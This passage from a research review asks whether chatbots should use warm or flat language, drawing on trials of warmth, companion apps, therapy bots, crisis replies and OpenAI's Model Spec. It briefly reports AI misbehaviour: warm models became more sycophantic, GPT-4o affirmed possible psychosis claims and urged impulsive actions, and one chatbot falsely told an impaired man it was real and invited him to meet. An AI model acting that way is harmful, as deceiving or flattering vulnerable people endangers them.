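As warmth increased, liking and attachment both peaked at a strength of +0.5 and were lower at +1. The researchers scored 100 models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to about +0.28, fairly close to the peak. Making such a model much colder would probably make people less attached to it, but making it effusive might also do so.

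The trial is most informative about health, because it measured anxiety, depression, well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. The warm and cold groups' emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Even if the true difference were 0.05, a random person from the better-off group would have only about a 51 percent chance of having better emotional health than a random person from the other group. The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). A sizable average benefit or harm is therefore unlikely in the general population at 5 to 10 minutes of use a day. A small group of vulnerable people could still experience larger effects without noticeably changing the average.

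The topic of conversation mattered more than the style. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people in a separate study who talked to the model only once suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm and the political ones did some good, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation studies.

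Even this trial did not vary tone alone, because the vector also changed how readily the model agreed with users. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 percent at a strength of −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than participants experienced. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from being agreed with, which would fit the finding that training a model to be warm makes it less accurate.

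Neither trial reports whether people saw a doctor, took their medication or called a crisis line. Li and colleagues' experiment with exercise coaches varied empathy and measured behavior, but it is too small to establish whether empathy affects behavior.

### Crosswords, diaries and waiting lists

Trials that compare a chatbot with another activity can show whether talking to a chatbot helps or harms people. They provide little evidence about the effects of a flat style, because no participant used a chatbot with that style.

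In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play online word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Of the 183 people who started, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

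The researchers mainly wanted to test their suspicion that a chatbot affects people's social lives to the extent that they anthropomorphize it. They used a mediation analysis, the method Seitz used for warmth and authenticity. Each extra point of desire for social connection went with 0.54 points more anthropomorphism, and each extra point of anthropomorphism went with 0.30 points more perceived impact on social life, whether good or bad. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.16, a little over half of the total effect of 0.29.

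The researchers did not vary how human Replika sounded, so their results don't establish that anthropomorphism caused the impact or that a less human-sounding chatbot would have less influence on people's relationships. Among people who played the word games, each extra point of anthropomorphism went with 0.31 points more perceived impact, practically the same as for Replika. A word game is unlikely to affect someone's friendships by seeming conscious, so some people may simply give higher answers to both kinds of question.

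The perceived impact was also mostly positive. By the last day, people who anthropomorphized Replika more were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71. Their scores on a separate scale of social health were no better, so the benefit may have been only perceived. If the benefit was real, developers could remove it by making the chatbot seem less human.

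The study found no sign that Replika was especially habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 22 percent of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62 percent of the word-game players. However, the researchers had paid these people to try a companion, and those who seek one out may behave differently. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people, which a three-week trial could easily miss.

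In a smaller experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 52 students in Singapore spent five evenings chatting with ChatGPT as a friend and five writing a journal, in random order. They rated AI as more empathetic after the chats than after the journaling (67.8 compared with 51.6 out of 100, a standardized mean difference of 0.74). Trust in AI (0.08) and dependence on it (0.11) hardly differed. Perceived empathy can therefore rise substantially with little change in trust, but the rise can't be attributed to the friendly style, because the experiment didn't include a less friendly chatbot for comparison.

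The students' self-esteem was slightly lower after the chats than after the journaling (2.63 versus 2.72 on a four-point scale). Ho and colleagues describe this as a negative effect of the chatbot, but they didn't measure self-esteem beforehand, so the journaling may have raised it while the chats had no effect. Self-esteem was also the only one of ten well-being outcomes to differ significantly. Ten independent tests with no real effects would produce at least one significant difference about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

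Some of the strongest results for symptoms come from chatbots designed for therapy. In the 2025 trial of Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot built at Dartmouth, 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, either used the chatbot for four weeks or joined a waiting list. Symptoms improved more among the people who used it. But Therabot offered therapeutic techniques as well as sympathy, and its users had something to do about their problems while the others waited. A version with a flat style might have worked just as well, or people might have soon stopped using it. Testing this would require a third group that received the same treatment in a flat style.

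### Bonds with a therapy chatbot

Supporters of a warm style could argue that it helps indirectly, by building a therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of nearly 300 studies of human therapy, which found a correlation of 0.278 between the quality of the alliance and the success of treatment. Squaring the correlation shows that the alliance accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in results, and part of that may be because clients who are getting better feel closer to their therapists.

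The bond is the part of the alliance that a flat chatbot most obviously puts at risk. The chatbot could still agree with the user on a goal, such as sleeping through the night, and on the steps toward it.

Xu and colleagues studied that bond through the diaries and interviews of 26 university students, who used two therapy chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, for two weeks each. Eighteen of them, including people with low and high well-being, reported at least a slight bond with one or both.

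Woebot acted like a coach. It started conversations, chose topics, gave advice and talked about itself more than Wysa did, and users mostly picked their answers from a list. Wysa waited, listened and let people write freely. Neither approach was better overall. Some students wanted to lead the conversation and others wanted guidance, and the bond depended on whether the chatbot's style suited them.

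Students said their bond with the chatbots was affected by things such as useful advice, privacy and freedom from judgment, which a chatbot with a flat style would still offer. It would lose other things they mentioned, such as a caring manner and colloquial language. The study doesn't show which of these mattered most, because the students used both chatbots unmodified, and the two differed in their menus and pictures as well as their wording. Both also relied mainly on prewritten dialogue, so the results may not apply to language models.

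### What people tell a chatbot

Style has only a small effect on how comfortable people feel about opening up. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised it by 6.7 points, more than twice the effect of a warm style. The difference between topics grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth, so a person who brings a personal problem to a fairly cold model may become more open with practice.

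Fang and colleagues had a language model score how much users disclosed, which is separate from how comfortable they felt. Users of the engaging voice revealed more information and more of their thoughts than users of the neutral voice, but expressed their feelings to about the same extent. Text users disclosed the most, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking aloud. Experiments on self-disclosure have found that a chatbot can also get users to disclose more by telling them about its own troubles, but neither of the trials discussed here tested that technique separately.

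The interviews by Cao and colleagues suggest why a flat tone might make little difference to disclosure. Although most participants doubted that AI could feel for them, they said its usefulness and detailed understanding of their situation led them to reveal more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. If that is typical, people would still confide in a chatbot that never said "I'm so sorry." The study had no comparison group, though, so it can't show how much more these people disclosed.

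Disclosing more could help or harm the biopsy patient. If the patient mentions a new lump to a clinic's chatbot and a nurse reads the message, the clinic could bring the next appointment forward. A general-purpose chatbot may also give better advice if it knows about the lump, but a company would then hold a sensitive fact about the patient's health. A flat style that discouraged the patient from mentioning the lump would protect their privacy but might delay their care.

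Changing the tone is thus an indirect way to protect privacy. The people Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted more control over when and how a chatbot expresses empathy, along with safer handling of their data. In the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, people who felt their conversations were private trusted AI more, and this link was stronger for women. For older and poorer users, however, trust had little to do with how often they sought support from AI. They cared about practical benefits, such as being able to use it at any hour. They might keep confiding in a chatbot they didn't trust, whatever its tone.

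### When the style changes overnight

The trials gave people one style from the start. When a company suppresses affective and self-referential language in an existing product, users may already be attached to the old style. The evidence about the effects of such a change comes mostly from what users have said and done.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many people considered warm, with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's main model. Some users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers but later withdrew it from ChatGPT, which led to more protests.

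The change clearly upset some people, but their complaints can't show how many others felt the same way, because contented users had little reason to post. They also can't show that tone was the cause, because GPT-5 was a different model and differed from GPT-4o in more than tone. GPT-4o had also been very agreeable, and some users may have missed that more than its warmth. Cao and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that one update had begun "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions." They also cite tests of 38 models in which GPT-4o affirmed claims that suggested possible psychosis 68 percent of the time.

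Replika users have reacted similarly. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Linnea Laestadius and coauthors of people who had become emotionally dependent on the app, which they found intimate and always present. They reported intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. Because the study looked at people already harmed by their dependence, it shows how bad the loss can be but not how common it is.

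At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their model, and 44 percent did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 percent felt worse afterward, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent for the other versions. This is some experimental evidence that a very cold reply at an emotional moment can hurt people even after a month to get used to the style. The trial did not switch anyone from a warm version to a cold one, so it can't show how much worse a sudden change would feel.

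## Which conversations call for a flat style?

Few sensitive conversations seem to need a fully flat style. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a relative needs to be told plainly that they are talking to a chatbot, and a government office's chatbot probably shouldn't commiserate about the office's decisions. But in both cases the chatbot can acknowledge what the person is going through. This conclusion is based more on argument than on data, because the main trials of chatbot style did not recruit people in crisis or with dementia.

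### Three messages, two replies each

*Who Cares?* (Branch and Covaci, 2026) compares the two styles on three invented messages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered them under two sets of instructions. One asked for a warm tone that acknowledged feelings, expressed care and treated the problem as shared. The other asked for a neutral, task-focused tone with no emotional language or hint of companionship. Branch and Covaci lightly edited the replies and then considered what each might lead a user to expect. No users took part, so the comparison can identify possible problems but can't show how people would react.

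Branch and Covaci argue that warmth raises people's expectations of what a chatbot will do for them. They think the risk comes from the gap between the role the wording implies and what the system can do.

| Message | What the warm reply implies | What the system can do | Branch and Covaci's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suicidal person asks the chatbot to "just stay with me" | Continuing company | Answer when the person types, suggest help, draft a message | Neither style is clearly better, so combine them |
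| A confused person says the chatbot sounds like their daughter and asks it to come over | A human presence | Talk, help with a call | A flat style may be better |
| A rejected applicant asks what happened and what to do next | An ally | Explain the notice and the options | A flat style may be better if it isn't dismissive |

A suicidal person writes that they haven't slept in days and don't want to call anyone. The warm reply opens with "I'm really glad you told me this" and offers to stay "in this conversation." The flat one opens with "Your message indicates acute distress and possible risk of self-harm." Both recommend emergency services and a crisis line, and offer to help the person write to someone they trust.

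Branch and Covaci worry that the offer to stay could lead the person to expect care that the system can't continue after the session. But a flat reply could feel dismissive to someone who has just asked for company, and people in crisis often leave after a single exchange. The first worry depends partly on the product, since a chatbot with memory could resume the conversation the next day, though it still couldn't stay with anyone in person overnight.

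The comparison also can't show whether a crisis reply needs claims of feeling or only some sign of understanding. The warm reply expresses gladness and sorrow on the chatbot's part, but neither reply includes validation, such as telling the person that anyone would struggle after days without sleep.

Neither reply mentions that some crisis services accept text messages, which might matter more than tone to a person who refuses to phone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public rulebook for how its models should behave, includes a sample reply to a suicidal American that gives one number to call and another to text.

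There is some evidence that developers can improve crisis replies, but it doesn't show which style works best. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT developed with more than 170 mental health experts. The update led to 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards for conversations about distress. This figure doesn't measure how the replies affected the people who read them. The update also aimed to improve how ChatGPT recognized distress and directed people to help, so tone was only part of the change.

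### "You sound like my daughter"

The case of the confused person has a real precedent. Branch and Covaci cite a Reuters report about a 76-year-old man with cognitive decline who died after exchanges with a flirtatious chatbot. The chatbot had repeatedly assured him it was real and had invited him to meet in person.

In Branch and Covaci's example, the flat reply begins, "I am a computer assistant, not your daughter." The warm one first recognizes that the person wants comfort and company, then says that the chatbot isn't their daughter and can't come. Branch and Covaci suggest that someone with a cognitive impairment may take in the warmth and miss the correction. They would therefore use a flat style by default with people who may not be able to tell a system from a person.

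However, the warm reply's more basic fault is that it never mentions that the speaker is a machine, even though the instructions asked the model to be honest about its limits as an AI. A confused reader could conclude that some other woman was on the line. The flat reply may be safer mainly because it starts by saying that the speaker is a machine, which a warm reply could also do.

A ban on all self-referential language would delete "I am a computer assistant," the most important statement in the flat reply.

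Both replies suggest contacting the daughter, which could be a serious mistake. The person might have dementia and have forgotten that their daughter died, or might be a grieving parent who remembers. Asking "Is there someone who could come over?" would avoid the problem. A blunt correction could also distress someone who keeps forgetting and has to learn each time that their daughter isn't there. Branch and Covaci acknowledge that the flat reply may be less comforting, but they have no data on how people with dementia respond to either reply.

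### Sympathy from the office that said no

The rejected applicant's problem is mainly practical. The warm reply begins with "I'm sorry you're dealing with that" and offers to identify the reason for the decision and the next step. The flat reply offers to find the reason, the evidence, the deadline and the appeal options, and to draft a request for clarification if the notice gives no reason.

Branch and Covaci object that a public office's chatbot seems to take the applicant's side when it sympathizes, although it represents the authority that made the decision. This could make the applicant less likely to question the decision. The objection fits the customer service experiments described earlier, in which empathy from a company's chatbot sometimes made matters worse after the company had let people down. The objection is much weaker when the applicant takes the letter to an independent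 chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude.

Again, the replies differ in content as well as tone. Only the flat one mentions the deadline, and an applicant who misses it may lose the right to appeal. But a model can express sympathy and mention the deadline in the same reply, so this pair is a better reason to check warm replies for omissions than to remove the warmth.

### When the chatbot doesn't understand

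An experiment on vaccine advice somewhat supports the idea that warmth raises expectations. In *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* (Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues, 2023), 196 unvaccinated Belgian adults questioned a chatbot for three to five minutes. The chatbot matched each question to a prewritten answer. For about half the participants, many of the answers included a supportive phrase, such as "Good question!", "I understand your concern" or a reminder that vaccination was their own choice.

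Participants then rated how well the chatbot had supported their autonomy, on a scale that included whether they had felt understood and whether the chatbot seemed to care about them. Ratings averaged 2.94 out of 5 with the supportive phrases and 3.05 without them. Willingness to use and recommend the chatbot averaged 3.15 with the phrases and 3.45 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the phrases had no detectable benefit, even on a scale that covered feeling understood.

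The phrases did seem to backfire when the chatbot often replied that it didn't understand. The published figures imply this formula for their effect on the autonomy rating:

effect = 0.03 − 3.36 × (share of answers that were "I don't understand")

If the chatbot never gave that answer, the phrases made almost no difference (+0.03 points). If it gave that answer 13 percent of the time, they lowered the rating by about 0.4 points. This also predicted less willingness to use the chatbot, through its link with perceived autonomy. The corresponding effect on intention to get vaccinated was tiny and only marginally significant.

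According to the paper, the phrases became harmful once more than 4 percent of answers were "I don't understand," but the threshold appears to be about 8 percent, or one answer in 12. The table behind the claim begins at about −4 percent, which is impossible for a share of answers, so its values must be distances from the average, which was itself 4 percent. People asked between eight and nine questions on average, so a single "I don't understand" would put a typical conversation over the threshold.

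Only 44 of the 196 people received this answer, so the finding depends on a small group. The researchers also didn't assign failures at random, and people who asked unusual questions may have had less patience with reassurance. Of the four measures of conversation quality they tested, they found an effect for only this one, though it would remain significant after a strict correction for four tests. The experiment can't show whether empathy, praise or reminders about choice caused the annoyance.

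One of the other three measures was the share of answers that were wrong, and it didn't change the effect of the supportive phrases. One possible reason is that people notice when a chatbot admits it doesn't understand but often can't tell when an answer is wrong. If so, the result is less reassuring for users of language models, which can give wrong answers fluently. Someone who gets a warm but mistaken answer about a lump may have no reason to trust it less.

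### Language and culture

The same style may seem cold to one person and considerate to another. Branch and Covaci cite research suggesting that most language models express empathy in a "low context" English style, whereas Chinese conversation is "high context" and leaves more unsaid. Deleting explicit statements of emotion might therefore do less harm in some languages than in others. The evidence on ratings is too limited to confirm this. In the lupus study described earlier, the language of the replies affected rheumatologists' and patients' ratings in opposite ways.

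A developer who guesses people's preferences from their language could easily get them wrong. In *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) review how Chinese medical ethics might guide the use of AI with patients. They recommend asking people about their cultural preferences rather than inferring them from ethnicity, language or past treatment. They also warn that a culturally familiar explanation can increase a patient's confidence in advice without making the advice safer.

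A person in the middle of a crisis shouldn't have to tell a chatbot which conversational style they want before getting help. A setting that people can choose in advance would help regular users, but not someone who opens a chatbot for the first time after a death.

### What OpenAI's rules remove

A developer can restrict some affective language and keep the rest. For conversations about mental health, OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* tells models to acknowledge the user's feelings and convey understanding, but not to pretend to know what the person is going through.

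In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions feeling sad and asks how the model is doing. OpenAI rejects a joke reply about cosmic rays getting the model down, because the model would be pretending to have feelings. It also rejects "I don't have feelings, but I can help answer your questions" as unnatural and unempathetic. The approved reply briefly deflects the question, expresses sympathy and invites the user to talk.

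In another example, the model may offer to talk with a lonely user but not promise companionship. It may write "I'm here if you'd like to talk," but not that it wishes it could hold the user or that talking to them makes it happy. In general, the model should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend. This seems sensible given the earlier finding that models told to act as a close friend endorsed users' views more often.

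The examples also show that a sympathetic phrase doesn't guarantee a sympathetic reply. In one, a user whose father died last year feels that friends are tired of hearing about it. OpenAI rejects a reply that begins "I'm so sorry to hear about the loss of your dad" and then says the friends probably are. A developer who counted affective phrases would score that reply as warmer than one that left out "I'm so sorry" but explained that grief often lasts longer than people expect.

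OpenAI has stricter rules for teenagers. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT will avoid romantic language with users under 18, and that it shouldn't foster emotional dependence or suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. OpenAI automatically moves people to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* quotes the company as saying that the model also shouldn't call itself a friend.

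The table compares these rules with the notices California introduced for minors in 2025 across the four kinds of language from the opening section.

| Rule | Naming or validating the user's feelings | The model's own feelings | Plain "I" | Experience or presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec* of October 2025 | Encouraged | "I'm sorry" allowed, pretended feelings not | Allowed | "I'm here to listen" allowed, pretending to know what the user is going through not |
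| ChatGPT for Teens | Allowed | Model must not imply any | Allowed | Model must not call itself a friend |
| Notices that a chatbot isn't human | No change | No change | No change | Adds a statement about what the chatbot is |

Experiments with adults suggest that the two OpenAI rules remove language that people can do without. Claims of feeling had little measurable effect on trust, and the rules leave validation in place. The teen rule is harder to judge, partly because those experiments didn't include teenagers. It is also unclear whether "I'm sorry to hear that" implies a feeling. If OpenAI applied the rule literally, a 15-year-old who wrote about bullying could receive a colder reply, unless the model wrote something like "That was cruel, and it makes sense that you're upset."

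The benefit of the teen rule is uncertain too. In Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Allison Mishkin says the company looked for "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to develop a relationship with the model. Her account isn't evidence that removing those cues prevents attachment. Removing them is still a reasonable precaution, especially as Fortune cites a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which half of American teens regularly used AI companions.

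*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay setting out OpenAI's approach, describes the goal as "warmth without selfhood." It also notes that people who are certain AI isn't conscious can still become deeply attached to it, so banning claims of feeling may not prevent dependence. But wording probably has some influence, since the relationship-seeking style made adults in the month-long British trial more likely to see a model as a friend.

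*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the October 2026 *Model Spec* drops most of OpenAI's detailed rules about style and relies instead on five values, including care. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer. The 2025 examples may therefore not all describe OpenAI's current policy. The company also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new version.

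The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to treating kindness as a matter of style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he calls it a mistake that the revision removed references to kindness and to loving humanity. By contrast, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue over rules. A model can't learn from a list of forbidden phrases when a frightened person needs reassurance. However, a user or regulator can check a specific rule, such as a ban on claiming feelings, more easily than a general commitment to care.

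Relying on users' preferences is risky because someone who wants to hear that they are right may ask the model to be warmer. The new *Model Spec* separately instructs the model not to tell people what it thinks they want to hear. A developer could therefore let users choose the model's tone but not whether it agrees with them, if the model can keep the two separate, though the experiments on warm fine-tuning suggest that this is difficult.

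Unlike a rule about style, a legal notice adds a self-referential sentence and leaves the rest of the chatbot's language unchanged, so a chatbot could display "I am not a human" and then write that its heart aches. The confused person may also have forgotten a notice shown at the start of the conversation by the time they ask the chatbot to come over, so the chatbot has to correct the confusion when it arises.

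Telling people that AI is involved can also have drawbacks. Han and colleagues cite an American survey experiment in which people trusted physicians less, and were less inclined to seek their help, when the physicians' profiles described AI-assisted diagnosis. Han and colleagues don't think this justifies hiding the AI. The participants were also judging doctors, not chatbots, so the result is only a reason to test how AI notices affect people who need help.

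### Acknowledgement, then steps

For the suicidal person, Branch and Covaci suggest combining the two styles. The reply would begin with a brief acknowledgement, then give prominent steps toward human help, without promising company beyond the conversation. Han and colleagues similarly argue that a system giving medical advice can acknowledge distress without presenting itself as a clinician with feelings, as long as an identifiable professional takes responsibility when the advice requires clinical judgment.

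The invented replies below apply this idea to the three cases.

| Situation | A mixed reply |
|---|---|
| A suicidal person asks for company and won't phone anyone | Days without sleep and the thought that others would be better off without you are a lot to carry. If you might act on that thought, contact emergency services now. Some crisis lines answer texts, so you may not have to phone. I can't be there with you, but I can help you write to someone who could come over. Who would you want that to be? |
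| A confused person takes the chatbot for a daughter | I'm a computer program. I'm not your daughter, and I can't come over. It sounds as if you'd like company tonight. Is there someone you'd like to call? |
| A rejected applicant asks a public office's chatbot for help | I'm an automated service of the office that made this decision. It's hard to respond to a rejection that doesn't explain itself. Paste the notice without your personal details, and I'll look for the reason, the deadline and how to appeal. If it gives no reason, I can draft a request for one. |

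These replies all use "I" without claiming a feeling. They differ mainly in what comes first. The reply to the suicidal person opens with an acknowledgement, because that person may stop reading if it begins like a form. The other two open with a fact about the chatbot, because the person could otherwise misunderstand whom they are dealing with.

A mixed design can still disappoint people. In the experiment with displayed "thinking" described earlier, some participants felt let down when plain advice followed a promise of emotional support. A short acknowledgement leads people to expect less support, which may reduce the problem, but it could start to seem automatic if every reply began with one.

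Models may also be bad at varying their style by topic, as GPT-4o-mini was when researchers told it to be warm only on emotional topics. A developer would have to check what the model writes in each situation.

The model also has to recognize the situation from very little evidence. "You sound like my daughter" could come from a person with dementia, a grieving parent or someone joking about being nagged to see a doctor. A reply meant for someone with dementia might insult the person joking, while joking back might leave a confused person believing that their daughter was on her way. When the situation is unclear, the safest reply is probably one that wouldn't harm any of them. For example, the model could state that it is a computer program, which would bother the person joking very little.

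Researchers could test these replies by measuring their effects as well as how warm they seem. Han and colleagues propose checking whether patients understand the AI's role, feel respected and can reach a clinician. In the three cases here, the most useful measures would be whether the suicidal person contacts someone, whether the confused person can later say what they were talking to, and whether the applicant appeals before the deadline.
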